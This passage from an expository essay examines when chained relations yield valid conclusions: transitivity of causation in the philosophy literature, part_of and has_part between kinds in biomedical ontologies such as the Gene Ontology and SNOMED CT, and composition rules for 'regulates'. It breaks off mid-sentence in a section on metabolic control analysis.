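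In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Production is when one event helps bring about another through a connected process, as when a throw breaks a bottle. In his main example, Suzy is flying to bomb a target when Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the dogfight takes place hundreds of miles away, and no process connects it to Suzy's plane.

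Hall then adds the enemy pilot's alarm clock. If it had not rung, the pilot would have overslept and Billy would not have shot him down. If Billy had not shot him down, there would have been no bombing. If dependence were transitive, the alarm would therefore be a cause of the bombing. But if the pilot had overslept, he would have been no threat, and Suzy would have bombed the target anyway. Hall concludes that production is transitive and dependence is not.

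The distinction explains the boulder case. The boulder produces the hiker's ducking, through light reaching his eyes and signals reaching his muscles. Ducking removes a threat, so his survival depends on it, but ducking does not produce his survival. The chain uses "cause" for two relations, much as the example of the musician's arm and the orchestra used "part" in two senses. The distinction explains the railway switch less well. The train's journey on the left-hand track produces its arrival, so if the flip helps to produce that journey, then by transitivity it also helps to produce the arrival. *Causes and Explanations*, which sets out an influential definition of causation using structural equations, also includes the objection that transitivity causes trouble even if the absence of an event does not count as a cause.

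### Can a better description save the chain?

Other defenders of transitivity argue that the middle event in the supposed counterexamples differs between the two premises. In an example from Douglas Ehring, someone throws potassium salts on a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame then ignites something nearby. The salts did not start the second fire. They made the flame purple, but the flame's heat ignited the object, so the two premises have no common middle term. Similarly, the philosopher L. A. Paul holds that the dog bite caused the press to be left-handed, whereas the explosion resulted from the press being a press. If so, these cases equivocate on the middle term and are not counterexamples to transitivity.

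Broadbent repeats two objections to this defence. The first is Hall's version of the dog-bite story, in which the injured man orders an underling to press the button. The order and the press are different events, so they are hard to treat as two aspects of one event, but the bite still does not seem to cause the explosion. The second is the boulder case, where the boulder made the hiker duck and that same act of ducking saved the hiker.

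Fixing the description in advance also blocks the defence. Suppose we define the middle event as a flame that has to be purple, so that a flame of any other colour would be a different event. The purple flame would not have occurred without the salts. If we remove it altogether, there is no flame and nothing catches light. Both links hold for one event under one description, but the salts still did not start the second fire.

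A possible reply uses Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than necessary. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, then "the triangle's being red" is a better cause of its peck than "the triangle's being scarlet". The purple flame is too specific in the same way, since a flame of any colour would have had the same effect. But if every cause had to be proportional, it would be false that the scarlet triangle made the pigeon peck, and many ordinary causal claims would also be false. A more modest rule drops general transitivity and allows causes to be chained only when each link is proportional. That rule blocks the inferences about the salts and the dog bite, but not those about the boulder and the switch.

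### Doing without transitivity

Hitchcock argues that transitivity is not worth defending, because we can explain the backup assassin case without it. He looks instead for an active route from cause to effect, which is one where the effect depends on the cause when everything on the other routes is held as it actually was. The supervisor did not shoot, so we hold that fixed and suppose that the trainee did not shoot either. The victim then survives, so the route from the trainee's shot to the death is active and the shot was a cause.

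Only one route leads from the dog bite to the explosion, and the explosion does not depend on the bite along it. Two routes lead from the boulder to the hiker's survival. To test the direct route, we hold his ducking fixed at 1, and he survives with or without the boulder. When we test the route through his ducking, there is no other variable to hold fixed, and his survival still does not depend on the boulder. Neither route is active, so the boulder was not a cause of his survival.

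These results depend on which variables the model includes. Hitchcock adds one to the boulder case for whether the boulder is one metre from the hiker's head. If we hold that variable at 1 but suppose the boulder never fell, the hiker sees nothing coming, does not duck and dies. The route through his ducking is now active, so the boulder's fall becomes a cause of his survival. Hitchcock excludes this variable because the calculation requires a boulder to appear near the hiker's head without having fallen, a possibility nobody would take seriously.

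The dog bite example can be changed in a similar way. If we take seriously the possibility of the dog mauling the man too badly for him to press anything, then the fact that it only bit his hand does seem to be a cause of the explosion. The railway switch example is harder for Hitchcock. With R held at 0, setting W to 0 stops the train from arriving, so the flip counts as a cause unless we have a reason to reject the model. Beckers and Vennekens complain that supporters of this approach find such reasons case by case.

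Broadbent objects that active routes do not explain why, in some cases, a cause of a cause is also a cause of the effect. He proposes that a cause must also pass a reverse test, which requires that if the effect had not occurred, the cause would not have occurred either. The boulder fails this test, since it would still have fallen if the hiker had died. But the test requires reasoning backwards from effect to cause, which Lewis banned, so it needs a different account of what "would have" means. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from what causal statements are useful for, and no longer from test cases such as these. He defines causation as dependence in some simplified version of a causal model.

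### When chaining is safe

Even without an agreed definition, one can say when a chain is safe. Halpern considers only links in which the effect depends on the cause, which nearly everyone in this tradition accepts as causal. Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes Z in this sense. He proves that X then causes Z if two further conditions hold:

1. For every value that Y can take, some value of X would bring it about.
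2. Every causal path from X to Z passes through Y.

The boulder meets the first condition, because the hiker ducks if and only if it falls. It fails the second because it also affects his survival directly, by threatening to hit him, which is why F appears in the equation L = (not F) or D. The dog bite meets the second condition, because it affects the bomb only through the button, but it fails the first, because the man presses the button whether or not he is bitten. The switch fails the second condition, because one path runs through the right-hand track.

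In Halpern's positive example, a student's A+ gets her into Cornell University, so she moves to Ithaca. With an A, she would have gone to a second university in another city, and with any lower grade, to a third. Her grade affects where she lives only through the university that admits her. Both conditions hold, so her A+ caused her move. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), which uses causation to explain a database's answers, includes a version of the second condition for its own definition of a cause.

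The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When there are several paths, X may still cause Z because their effects may not cancel. Halpern also gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. X causes Z if and only if Z would be different for some other value of X, combined with the value Y would then take. For the boulder, F = 0 gives D = 0, and together they give L = 1, as before. This test always gives the right answer about dependence, but it requires knowing how all three variables interact, which cannot be inferred from "X causes Y" and "Y causes Z" alone.

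Beckers and Vennekens offer a condition that also covers causes on which the effect does not depend. It uses a weaker relation than causation, called contributing. A fact contributes directly to an outcome if it is a necessary member of some set of actual facts that together guarantee the outcome, and it contributes indirectly through a series of such steps. Contributing is transitive, and every cause contributes to its effects. Under their condition, if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E, provided that the absence of C would not have contributed to E. The boulder does not meet this condition, because its absence would have guaranteed the hiker's safety. The billiards shot meets it, because the absence of a shot would not contribute to sinking a ball.

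The condition is based on a principle that Carolina Sartorio proposed in 2005: if an event is a cause, its absence would not have been a cause of the same effect. The switch example shows why this principle conflicts with transitivity. If dependence is sufficient for causation and causation is transitive, then flipping the switch causes the train to arrive, and leaving the switch alone would also have caused it to arrive. One of the three assumptions must be rejected, and Beckers and Vennekens reject unrestricted transitivity. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues instead that Sartorio's principle is hard to accept in general.

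Contributing plays the same role here as the broad sense of "part" does for Varzi. It is a less useful fallback, though, because few people would find it informative to be told that the boulder contributed, in the technical sense, to the hiker's survival.

A reader told that A causes B and B causes C should ask whether A also affects C in some other way, and whether the change A makes to B matters to C. *Com$^2$* (2025), a test set for language models, describes two related faults: scene drift (the two links would not occur in the same situation) and threshold effect (A affects B too weakly for B to cause C).

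### Causes and parts together

Some chains combine causes with parts. Under the dependence test, a cause of a part is a cause of the whole if the whole would not have occurred without that part. Suppose a letter caused a man to turn up for a duel. His turning up was part of the duel, and there would have been no duel without it, so the letter was a cause of the duel. But if a substitution caused a goal in a football match, it did not cause the match, which would have taken place anyway.

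The answer therefore depends on how much an event could have differed and still have been the same event. If every detail of the match were essential to it, a match without that goal would have been a different match, and the substitution would have caused the one that took place. Lewis thought this standard far too strict. In a passage that Hall quotes, he imagines a doctor who keeps a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08. If the exact time were essential to the death, the doctor would have caused it. "It is one thing to postpone an event, another to cancel it," Lewis wrote. Hall replies that such judgments are less decisive than they look, partly because people tend to name only the most striking causes.

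One causal link and one part-whole link can combine in four ways, and none of the resulting inferences is valid in general. The examples are invented, except the last, which comes from Lewis.

| Premises | Tempting conclusion | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| C causes P, and P is part of E | C causes E | A substitution causes a goal in a match |
| C causes E, and P is part of E | C causes P | A sponsor's money makes a festival possible, but the choir would have sung that evening anyway |
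| P is part of C, and C causes E | P causes E | A storm causes a flood, but its thunder does not |
| P is part of C, and P causes E | C causes E | A nerve signal is part of raising one's arm and causes the arm to rise |

If part of an event causes something, we can usually infer that the whole event causes it too. For example, if lightning starts a fire, so does the storm that the lightning belongs to. But Lewis noted that raising one's arm seems to be a long process that begins with events inside the body and ends when the arm goes up. If so, the arm's rising is part of the action. In theories such as Lewis's, an event does not cause its own parts, so the action cannot cause the arm to rise. Yet it is natural to say that raising one's arm causes it to rise, just as raising a flag causes the flag to rise.

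Theories of causation mostly avoid this problem by requiring cause and effect to be wholly distinct. Hall assumes that we can tell when two events overlap, and Hitchcock rules out any model in which one event depends on another that is not distinct from it. The requirement prevents some bad inferences, such as that the first half of a football match caused the match because it led to a goal in the second half. It does not settle the case of the substitution, which we could regard as either part of the match or a decision the coach made beforehand. Even if we regard it as an earlier decision, we cannot tell from the premises whether the match would have gone ahead without the goal.

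## What changes when relations hold between kinds instead of individual things?

When biologists write "The nucleus is part of the cell", they usually mean nuclei and cells in general, even though both nouns are singular. Biomedical ontologies consist almost entirely of such statements about kinds, because they record general scientific findings rather than facts about a particular sample. Chaining these statements can produce invalid inferences even if parthood between individual things is always transitive, because the statements may not concern the same individuals.

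Two projects matter most here. The Gene Ontology is a set of standard terms for cell components, molecular functions and biological processes, which researchers use to describe what the products of genes do. The OBO Relations Ontology is, as OBO (2024) describes it, a collection of relations for use across a wide variety of biological ontologies. (OBO stands for Open Biomedical Ontologies.)

A kind has no mass or location, so one kind cannot lie inside another. "Nucleus part_of cell" must therefore be shorthand for a statement about individual nuclei and cells. It could mean that every nucleus is part of a cell, that every cell has a nucleus, or only that a nucleus can be part of a cell. Smith, Ceusters and colleagues (2005), in *Relations in biomedical ontologies*, report that before 2004 the Gene Ontology allowed three conflicting readings of "part of", including possible parthood and necessary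 parthood. As a result, three of its four rules for reasoning with its hierarchies were logically incorrect.

Statements about possible parthood cannot always be chained. An axon, the long fibre of a nerve cell, can be part of a cell, and a cell can be part of an oak tree, but no axon is part of an oak. "Part" has the same sense in both premises. The inference fails because the cells that have axons are not the cells that make up oaks.

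### The all-some reading

Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with individuals. They treat parthood between individuals as a basic relation, which they do not define but which obeys the axioms of mereology, including transitivity. For cells, organs and other things that persist while they change, the relation also includes a time, because such things gain and lose parts. Transitivity then requires both links to hold at the same time:

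if c is part of d at time t, and d is part of e at time t, then c is part of e at time t.

Suppose a screw fell out of an engine in January and a mechanic put the engine into a car in March. The screw was once part of the engine, and the engine is now part of the car, but the screw was never part of the car.

The relation between kinds comes next. For two kinds C and D:

A kind C is part_of a kind D if and only if, whenever something is a C, it is part of something that is a D at that time.

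In this all-some reading, every C is part of some D. "Cell part_of oak tree" is false under this definition because most cells belong to other organisms, so the chain about axons has a false premise. The definition for processes has the same form but leaves out the time. For example, M phase, the stage in which a cell divides, is part_of the cell cycle.

The definition of is_a, which means "is a subtype of", must also refer to time. C is_a D if whatever is a C at some time is also a D at that time. Without "at that time", "adult is_a child" would be true, because every adult was once a child.

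The all-some reading is so strict that a single severed finger makes "finger part_of hand" false. Smith and colleagues also define a weaker relation, temporary_part_of, for things that need to be part of the whole only at some time in their existence. This relation cannot be chained safely, because the times may differ, as they did for the screw. The Foundational Model of Anatomy, a large ontology of the adult human, avoids the problem differently, by describing an idealized, or "canonical", body. Its statements may be false of a patient who has had surgery, and so may anything a program infers from them about that patient.

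### Why part_of and has_part are not inverses

If one individual is part of another, then the second has the first as a part. It is tempting to assume that statements about kinds can be turned round in the same way. Smith and colleagues show that they cannot, with the example "human testis part_of human". Every human testis is part of a human, but not every human has a testis. Their definition of has_part therefore makes a separate claim:

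D has_part C if and only if, at any time when something is a D, it has a part that is a C.

"C part_of D" and "D has_part C" can each be true without the other. Every cell nucleus is part of a cell, but some cells have no nucleus. Running always includes breathing, so "running has_part breathing" is true, but most breathing is not part of a run. When both statements hold, Smith and colleagues say that C is an integral_part_of D.

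Ontologies that do not separate these claims can imply false statements. Schulz, Markó and Hahn, in *Spatial location and its relevance for terminological inferences in bio-ontologies*, report that the Foundational Model of Anatomy uses part_of as a claim in both directions. Its statement that the rectum is part of the female pelvis therefore implies that every rectum is in a female pelvis.

A false reversal can also lead to other false conclusions. Suppose someone turns "cell nucleus part_of cell" into "cell has_part cell nucleus". Mature human red blood cells are cells, so it would follow that they have nuclei, but they have none. The inference is valid, but the reversed premise is false.

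Adjacency is symmetric between individual things but not between kinds. If one thing is next to another, the second is also next to the first. But although every seminal vesicle is next to a urinary bladder, not every urinary bladder is next to a seminal vesicle, because women have bladders and no seminal vesicles. A relation between kinds therefore does not automatically have the logical properties of the relation of the same name between individuals.

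### Which chains hold

Transitivity does carry over for part_of, and one can prove it from the definitions. The simplest proof concerns is_a followed by part_of. Suppose that A is_a B and B part_of C:

1. Take any individual a that is an A at some time t.
2. Because A is_a B, a is also a B at t.
3. Because B part_of C, there is some individual c that is a C at t, and a is part of c at t.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on which A we chose, so every A is part of some C. Therefore A part_of C.

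For instance, the nucleus of a neuron is_a cell nucleus, and a cell nucleus is part_of a cell, so the nucleus of a neuron is part_of a cell.

Suppose that A part_of B and B part_of C. Any a that is an A at t is part of some b that is a B at t. Every B is part of some C, so b is part of some c that is a C at t. By transitivity between individuals, a is part of c at t. Therefore A part_of C. For example, a nuclear membrane is part_of a cell nucleus and hence of a cell. The second premise must hold for every B because b could be any B. If only some Bs were parts of Cs, b might not be one of them, as in the oak tree example.

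If A has_part B and B part_of C, the proof fails. Any a has some b as a part, and that b is part of some c. We can conclude that a and c share a part, but not that either is part of the other. In standard anatomy, a hand has_part palm, a palm is part_of an arm (the whole upper limb), and the hand is part of the arm. An arm also has_part palm, and a palm is part_of a hand, but the arm is not part of the hand. The two chains have the same form, so the form alone cannot establish whether A is part of C.

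The same method gives a composition table for the three relations:

| First link | then is_a | then part_of | then has_part |
|---|---|---|---|
| is_a | is_a | part_of | has_part |
| part_of | part_of | part_of | neither is_a, part_of nor has_part |
| has_part | has_part | only that the two share a part | has_part |

In the table, only part_of followed by has_part has no result. A nucleus is part of a cell and every cell has a cell membrane, but the nucleus and the membrane are separate parts of the cell.

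With such a table, a program can reduce a long chain one pair at a time. Gene Ontology's *Relation composition*, a page for the ontology's editors, gives an example about mitosis, the division of a cell's nucleus. Slightly shortened, the example says that mitosis is part_of M phase, M phase is_a cell cycle phase, a cell cycle phase is_a cell cycle process, and a cell cycle process is part_of the cell cycle. The two is_a links combine into "M phase is_a cell cycle process". Combining this with the first part_of link gives "mitosis part_of cell cycle process", and combining that with the last link gives "mitosis part_of cell cycle". The program can combine the pairs in any order and reach the same conclusion.

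### From kinds of activity to particular proteins

Researchers use the Gene Ontology mainly through annotations, which link a gene product, such as a protein, to a term. When someone searches for a broad term, the search tool can also return products annotated to narrower terms. This saves a lot of work, but the inference is valid only if the chain of relations from the narrower term to the broad one permits it.

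The Gene Ontology allows a protein annotated with one term to be annotated with a second term if is_a or part_of links the first to the second. Tyrosine kinase activity is_a kinase activity, so a protein that has tyrosine kinase activity has kinase activity. The inner mitochondrial membrane is part_of the mitochondrion, so a protein in that membrane is in a mitochondrion.

The Gene Ontology documentation also warns against grouping annotations across has_part relations. Its example is the activity of receptor tyrosine kinases, proteins that receive signals at the surface of a cell and attach phosphate groups to other proteins. This activity might have ATP hydrolysis, the splitting of the energy-carrying molecule ATP, as a part, but it would still be wrong to group all annotations to kinase activity under ATP hydrolysis.

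That grouping wrongly extends a statement about receptor tyrosine kinases to all kinases. A has_part statement carries over to narrower kinds, as the table shows, but not to broader ones. The grouping would still be faulty if it covered only receptor tyrosine kinases, because knowing that an activity includes a step is not enough to tell which protein carries out that step. Gene Ontology's *Has part* lists a clearer case. Glycolysis, the process by which cells break down glucose, has_part a particular dehydrogenase activity. Different enzymes carry out the steps of glycolysis, so a protein that takes part in it need not have that activity.

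The editors therefore apply the rule "no inference possible" to gene products whenever the second link is has_part. This prevents over-inference but also blocks some true conclusions. For example, a DNA-binding transcription factor is a protein that controls genes by binding to DNA, and the ontology records this binding as part of its activity. Every such protein binds DNA, but tools may not infer the annotation, so someone has to add it separately. The editors call this unsatisfactory and propose restricting has_part to listing the members of protein complexes.

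### Property chains as permissions

A reasoning program can follow chains of is_a because the ontology language supplies that rule, but the ontology's builders have to declare that part_of is transitive. To combine two different relations into a third, they declare a property chain.

In the OBO format, a text format for ontologies, three tags do this work. Mungall and Ireland, in *The OBO Flat File Format Guide, version 1.4*, explain that relationships in this format have the all-some reading by default, and that the tags belong to the definition of a relation, here called R:

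| Tag | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| is_transitive | R, then R, gives R | part_of, then part_of, gives part_of |
| transitive_over S | R, then S, gives R | located in, then part_of, gives located in |
| holds_over_chain R1 R2 | R1, then R2, gives R | sister of, then parent of, gives aunt of |

The last tag is the most general, since all three relations can differ. (Rules for "regulates" use these tags too.)

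A chain permits an inference in one direction only. "Rosa is Lea's aunt" does not imply that Rosa has a brother or sister who is Lea's parent, because Rosa may be an aunt by marriage. The format has a separate tag, equivalent_to_chain, for relations that also permit the reverse inference to a middle term.

If no rule covers a combination of relations, the program draws no conclusion. The Gene Ontology's editors distinguish two such cases in their table. Some cells mark a mistake, because the two relations should never occur in that order. Others mark a legitimate connection that the editors have so far chosen not to name. In the second case, a search tool should leave the gene product out of its results, because the ontology does not describe how the product relates to the term.

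Declared chains can also use relations other than "part of". SNOMED International's *Additional Logic Features* gives an example from SNOMED CT, a large terminology for health records. A tablet has calcium carbonate as its active ingredient, and calcium carbonate is a modification of calcium. If the builders declare that "has active ingredient" chains with "is modification of", the program can classify the tablet as a calcium tablet, which it could not do otherwise.

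Sometimes an ontology language does not let builders declare a true rule. For example, if x is part of y, or is y itself, and y is a proper part of z, then x is a proper part of z. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues point out that OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies, does not accept this rule alongside another true rule, that every proper part is a part. Each relation would then help to define the other, and the standard forbids such circles. Some reasoning programs for a simpler language accept both rules. A missing inference may therefore reflect the limits of the ontology language rather than anatomy.

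### Where is the disease?

Location normally carries over from part to whole, which is useful in medicine. Baader and colleagues declare that "has location" followed by "proper part of" gives "has location", and apply the rule to injuries:

1. An injury to a finger has its location in a finger.
2. Every finger is a proper part of a hand.
3. By the declared chain, the injury has its location in a hand.
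4. The ontology defines an injury to the hand as any injury with a location in a hand, so an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand.

A doctor who searches a hospital's records for hand injuries will then also find finger injuries. But if we replace "injury" with "amputation" in the same four steps, they classify a finger amputation as a hand amputation.

Baader and colleagues prevent this with a narrower relation, "has exact location", which, like the narrower relation in Varzi's door handle example, does not carry over to the whole. They define amputation of the hand as an amputation whose exact location is a hand. An exact location is also a location, and the broader relation does carry over, so the program can still infer that the amputation of a finger took place somewhere in the hand, but not that the patient lost the hand.

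Schulz and colleagues make this distinction with two other relations. A process is located in a body part if it happens anywhere within that part, but the part is a participant only if the process involves it as a whole. Removing a toe is an amputation *at* a foot but not *of* a foot. The same distinction applies to diseases. Glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's tiny filters, counts as nephritis because nephritis is inflammation anywhere in a kidney. Appendicitis does not count as gastroenteritis, although the appendix is part of the digestive tract, because gastroenteritis affects the tract as a whole. Schulz and colleagues admit that "participant" still lacks a clear definition and suggest exact location as an alternative.

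Ordinary medical language rarely marks whether a term refers to a whole body part or only some of it. Seyed, Rector and colleagues note in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT* that it normally takes medical knowledge to see that an operation on the hand may involve only a finger, while an amputation of the hand cannot. "Pancarditis" is a rare exception, since "pan" indicates inflammation throughout the heart. Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, is therefore a kind of carditis but not of pancarditis. When "of the hand" appears in a medical note, the grammar doesn't help a language model tell the two cases apart any more than it helps a human reader.

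Exact location does not explain every failure. Mitosis takes place in cells, and every liver has cells as parts, but mitosis in general is not a liver process. The rule for location would apply only if every cell were part of a liver. Schulz and colleagues trace the error to the direction of the statement about kinds. Reading "liver has_part cell" as "cell part_of liver" reverses it, as in the red blood cell example.

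At first, the builders of SNOMED CT had to handle these cases without such rules, because the simple logic they used could not express that part_of is transitive. They divided each body part into three concepts. For the hand, these are the entire hand, the parts of the hand, and "hand structure", which covers both. "Finger structure" is a subtype of "part of hand", so the program could infer part_of relations by following chains of is_a, which it already supported. Injuries to the hand are assigned to "hand structure", and amputations of the hand to the entire hand.

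The method works only if the builders choose the right concept every time. Baader and colleagues warn that linking an amputation to the structure by mistake can make the loss of a finger count as the loss of an arm. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) found in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* that the terminology mixed is_a with other relations, mostly part_of. *SNOMED CTs Problem List* (2007) describes a further problem with names. The terminology labelled both the organ and "kidney structure" as "Kidney". A glomerulus, one of the kidney's filters, is a kidney structure, so the program classified it correctly, but the shared label made it look as if a glomerulus were a kidney.

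## What follows when one biological process regulates another?

Cells adjust how fast they break down glucose, how often they divide and when they die. The Gene Ontology records these adjustments with the relation "regulates", which links one process to another process or to a quality such as cell size. Gene Ontology explains that the relation has the same all-some reading as part_of, so "A regulates B" means that every A regulates some B.

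Gene Ontology's *regulation* template, used to name regulatory processes, defines the regulation of a process as anything that "modulates the frequency, rate or extent" of it. The *negative regulation* template covers anything that "stops, prevents or reduces" that frequency, rate or extent, while positive regulation increases it. Anything that negatively regulates a process also regulates it, but "A regulates B" doesn't specify whether the regulation is positive or negative.

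The 2024 release of the Relations Ontology from OBO has a stricter definition. A process p regulates a process q if and only if:

1. p is causally upstream of q, which requires that p ends before q does and is not part of q.
2. p does not run constantly but varies with conditions.
3. p changes the rate or magnitude of q by affecting something that carries out q or a part of q.

The first condition means that a step of glycolysis, the breakdown of glucose, can influence glycolysis without regulating it. A note on the definition reads "Regulation precludes parthood". The second condition excludes processes that run steadily in the background, even if q could not happen without them.

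### The wiki's rules for three chains

If A regulates B and B is part of C, the composition table on the Gene Ontology editors' wiki gives "A regulates C", and the regulation stays positive or negative as it was. A process that speeds up one step of glycolysis would therefore count as speeding up glycolysis.

Suppose A regulates B and B regulates C. According to GO Wiki, regulates is not transitive, so it does not follow that A regulates C, and the composition table has no named relation for this chain. The likely reason is that the Gene Ontology's documentation describes regulation as one process directly affecting another. If A affects C only through B, it does not affect C directly. "Direct part of" is not transitive for the same reason.

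The editors did accept that one process can regulate another regulating process. GO Wiki's *Regulates Meeting Minutes 4* (2008) gives the example of vasoconstriction, the narrowing of blood vessels, which regulates their size. Some other process regulates vasoconstriction, and it would be natural to say that this process also indirectly regulates vessel size.

In the third chain, A is part of B and B regulates C. The main table has no named relation between A and C here either. When a hormone reaches a cell, it binds to a receptor, the receptor activates other proteins, and the last of these proteins changes the rate of glycolysis. The binding is part of a process that regulates glycolysis, but it would not change the rate without the later steps.

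Two editors, whom the wiki calls David and Tanya, proposed relations to fill both gaps. Two regulates links in a row would give "indirectly regulates", and part_of followed by regulates would give "regulates". They noted that the second rule "assumes that the other parts of B will occur". That assumption resolves the hormone example, but it is not always enough. Suppose the signalling process also includes a step that clears the hormone away. This step weakens the signal even if every other part occurs, yet under the proposal it would count as positively regulating glycolysis if the whole process does.

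### What the Relations Ontology now declares

The wiki's rules are old, and those in the Relations Ontology are almost the opposite. The relation regulates is transitive in both the February 2023 and March 2025 OBO releases, and neither release lists a rule for regulates followed by part_of.

| Chain | Wiki's main table | Editors' proposal | Relations Ontology, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| regulates, then part_of | regulates | no change | no rule listed |
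| regulates, then regulates | no named relation | indirectly regulates | regulates |
| part_of, then regulates | no named relation | regulates, if the other parts occur | no rule listed |

The lists of changes in the June 2025 and December 2025 releases of *oborel/obo-relations* (Mungall, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2025, 2026) don't mention the regulates relation, so the March rules probably still apply.

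The two sources disagree partly because "regulates" now covers more. In the Relations Ontology, it is a broad relation that includes both "directly regulates" and "indirectly regulates". Direct regulation requires a physical interaction between the things that carry out the two processes, as when one protein binds to another and changes its activity. GO Wiki's *Directly negatively regulates* similarly requires that no other activity come in between, but it also allows the first activity to work by producing or breaking down a small molecule that regulates the second. If one process directly regulates a second, and the second directly regulates a third, we can infer that the first regulates the third, but not that it does so directly. Varzi treated parthood the same way, with a broad relation that is transitive and narrower ones that need not be.

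Another declared rule resolves the blood vessel case: if one process regulates a second, and the second regulates a characteristic, then the first regulates that characteristic.

The ontology also has two rules for particular kinds of part. A process that ends with a regulating step regulates whatever that step regulates. For example, the hormone's signalling process regulates glycolysis because its last step does. A process that regulates a compound activity also regulates that activity's "effector activity", the component that delivers the output.

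### From a gene product to a search result

These rules also determine which genes or proteins a search should return. In an example on the wiki, a protein has a function in process a, and four links lead from there to e, the term a user has searched for: a is_a b, b is part_of c, c regulates d, and d is_a e. A search tool can work out whether to return the protein one link at a time:

1. The protein has a function in a, and a is_a b, so it has a function in b.
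2. Since b is part_of c, it has a function in c.
3. Since c regulates d, it bears some relation to d, but the main table has no name for that relation.

The tool should therefore leave the protein out. The wiki suggests naming the missing relation "functions as part of the regulation of", which would also carry over the last link to e. The tool could then report that no protein has the function e and offer to include proteins that function as part of its regulation. The Relations Ontology now has a similar relation, "involved in regulation of", which holds when something is involved in a process that regulates another process.

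The third step also explains why a gene involved in regulating glycolysis does not thereby take part in glycolysis. A gene takes part in a process only if its product carries out some of that process. The insulin receptor helps control how fast cells break down glucose, but it carries out none of the reactions. Because a regulating process cannot be part of the process it regulates, a role in the first does not amount to a role in the second. Some enzymes have both roles, for separate reasons, so knowing that a gene is involved in regulating glycolysis is not enough to tell whether it also takes part in glycolysis.

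Some tools follow regulates links anyway. This is useful in gene-set enrichment, which tests whether the genes from an experiment include more genes linked to some process than expected by chance. A researcher may want every gene with a causal connection to glycolysis, and the results are sound as long as they are labeled as causal connections. But GO Wiki's *Overview of Function-Process regulates links* warns that if a tool ignores the types of relation, a search for calcium channels will also return the proteins that regulate them.

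Another example on the wiki involves apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, and two genes with one annotation each. The gene Apoe has an annotation to "anti-apoptosis", which negatively regulates apoptosis. The gene Bcl2 has one to the positive regulation of anti-apoptosis. With the editors' proposed rules, the inferences are:

- Apoe has a function in a process that negatively regulates apoptosis, so it is a negative regulator of apoptosis.
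- Bcl2 has a function in a process that positively regulates anti-apoptosis, which negatively regulates apoptosis, so it is an *indirect* negative regulator of apoptosis.

A few lines later, the same page describes a search that should return Bcl2 as a "negative regulator" of apoptosis, without "indirect", which is a small over-inference by the page's own rules. Biologists do know Bcl2 as an inhibitor of apoptosis in its own right, but that knowledge does not come from this chain.

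### Two negatives and the paths around them

The editors' proposal for Bcl2 treats signs as in multiplication:

| First link | then positively regulates | then negatively regulates |
|---|---|---|
| positively regulates | indirectly positively regulates | indirectly negatively regulates |
| negatively regulates | indirectly negatively regulates | indirectly positively regulates |

If either link has no sign, the result is plain "indirectly regulates".

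In the Relations Ontology, two negatives also yield "positively regulates". But a note in the 2024 release gives a different default for mixed signs: the effects cancel and the influence is neutral. By that default, Bcl2's annotation would not imply any effect on apoptosis. This is hard to defend for a single path. When a driver presses harder on a brake, for example, the positive and negative links do not cancel, and the car slows down more.

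Multiplying signs works for one path at a time, but genes often affect each other along several. In an incoherent feed-forward loop, X activates Z directly and also activates Y, which represses Z. The chain through Y has one positive and one negative link, so the sign rule makes X an indirect negative regulator of Z. To see what happens to Z overall, take these invented equations, where each letter stands for the amount of a protein:

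Y = X²; Z = 10X / (1 + Y).

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |

Raising X from 0.5 to 1 increases Z, but raising it from 1 to 3 reduces Z. The total effect changes sign with the amount of X, even though every link keeps its sign.

The apparent effect of X on Z also depends on when Z is measured. Suppose that X jumps from 1 to 3 and the cell needs an hour to make more Y. At first Y is still 1, so Z rises toward 30 / 2 = 15. When Y reaches 9, Z falls to 30 / 10 = 3. An experimenter would call X an activator if they measured Z early, but a repressor if they measured it the next day.

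Inferring the overall effect from two negative steps can fail in the same way. If X represses Y and Y represses Z, the chain makes X an indirect positive regulator of Z. But if X also represses Z directly, and this effect is stronger than the chain's, the total effect is negative, just as exercise can lower weight despite making people hungrier. Inferring the overall sign from the chain is safe if every path from X to Z runs through Y, or if the other paths do not outweigh the chain. The first condition is also one of Halpern's conditions for chaining causes.

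The Relations Ontology defines positive regulation as regulation that increases the rate or magnitude of the other process, which sounds like a claim about the total effect. On that reading, the ontology's rule for two negatives can produce a false statement. One could instead reasonably use "indirectly positively regulates" to describe only the path through Y, which is positive whatever else happens.

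### Does regulating a part regulate the whole?

The wiki's one positive rule, that if A regulates B and B is part_of C then A regulates C, also has exceptions. In many signalling cascades, one enzyme switches on a second, which switches on a third. The first enzyme's activity regulates the second's, and the second's activity is part of the cascade. The rule implies that the first enzyme's activity regulates the cascade, but that activity is also part of the cascade, and a process can't be part of what it regulates.

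The inferred sign can also be wrong. Suppose one step of a process slows another, so that speeding up the first slows the whole process. Under the wiki's rule, anything that positively regulates the first step also positively regulates the whole process, even though its effect on the process is negative.

An exchange on GitHub suggests that the Gene Ontology's staff came to doubt the rule. A user had noticed that a mouse genome database and AmiGO, a browser for the Gene Ontology, gave different results for "embryonic morphogenesis", the process by which an embryo takes shape. The staff found that a download from the mouse database contained 17 regulation terms that AmiGO left out, even when they set AmiGO to include regulation. One of these terms was for regulating how cells in the embryo's outer layer become committed to a fate, a process connected to embryonic morphogenesis through part_of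 links. A member of staff recalled a deliberate decision not to extend regulation along such links, because regulating part of a process does not always mean regulating the whole. The staff found no rule for doing so in the Relations Ontology. However, the writer of a later reply thought that the search was supposed to follow part_of and could not explain why the terms were missing.

Even where the rule holds, the conclusion may say very little. Metabolic control analysis, a method that biochemists developed in the 1970s, measures how strongly an enzyme controls the flux of a pathway, which is the rate at which material passes through it. For small changes, the flux control coefficient is:

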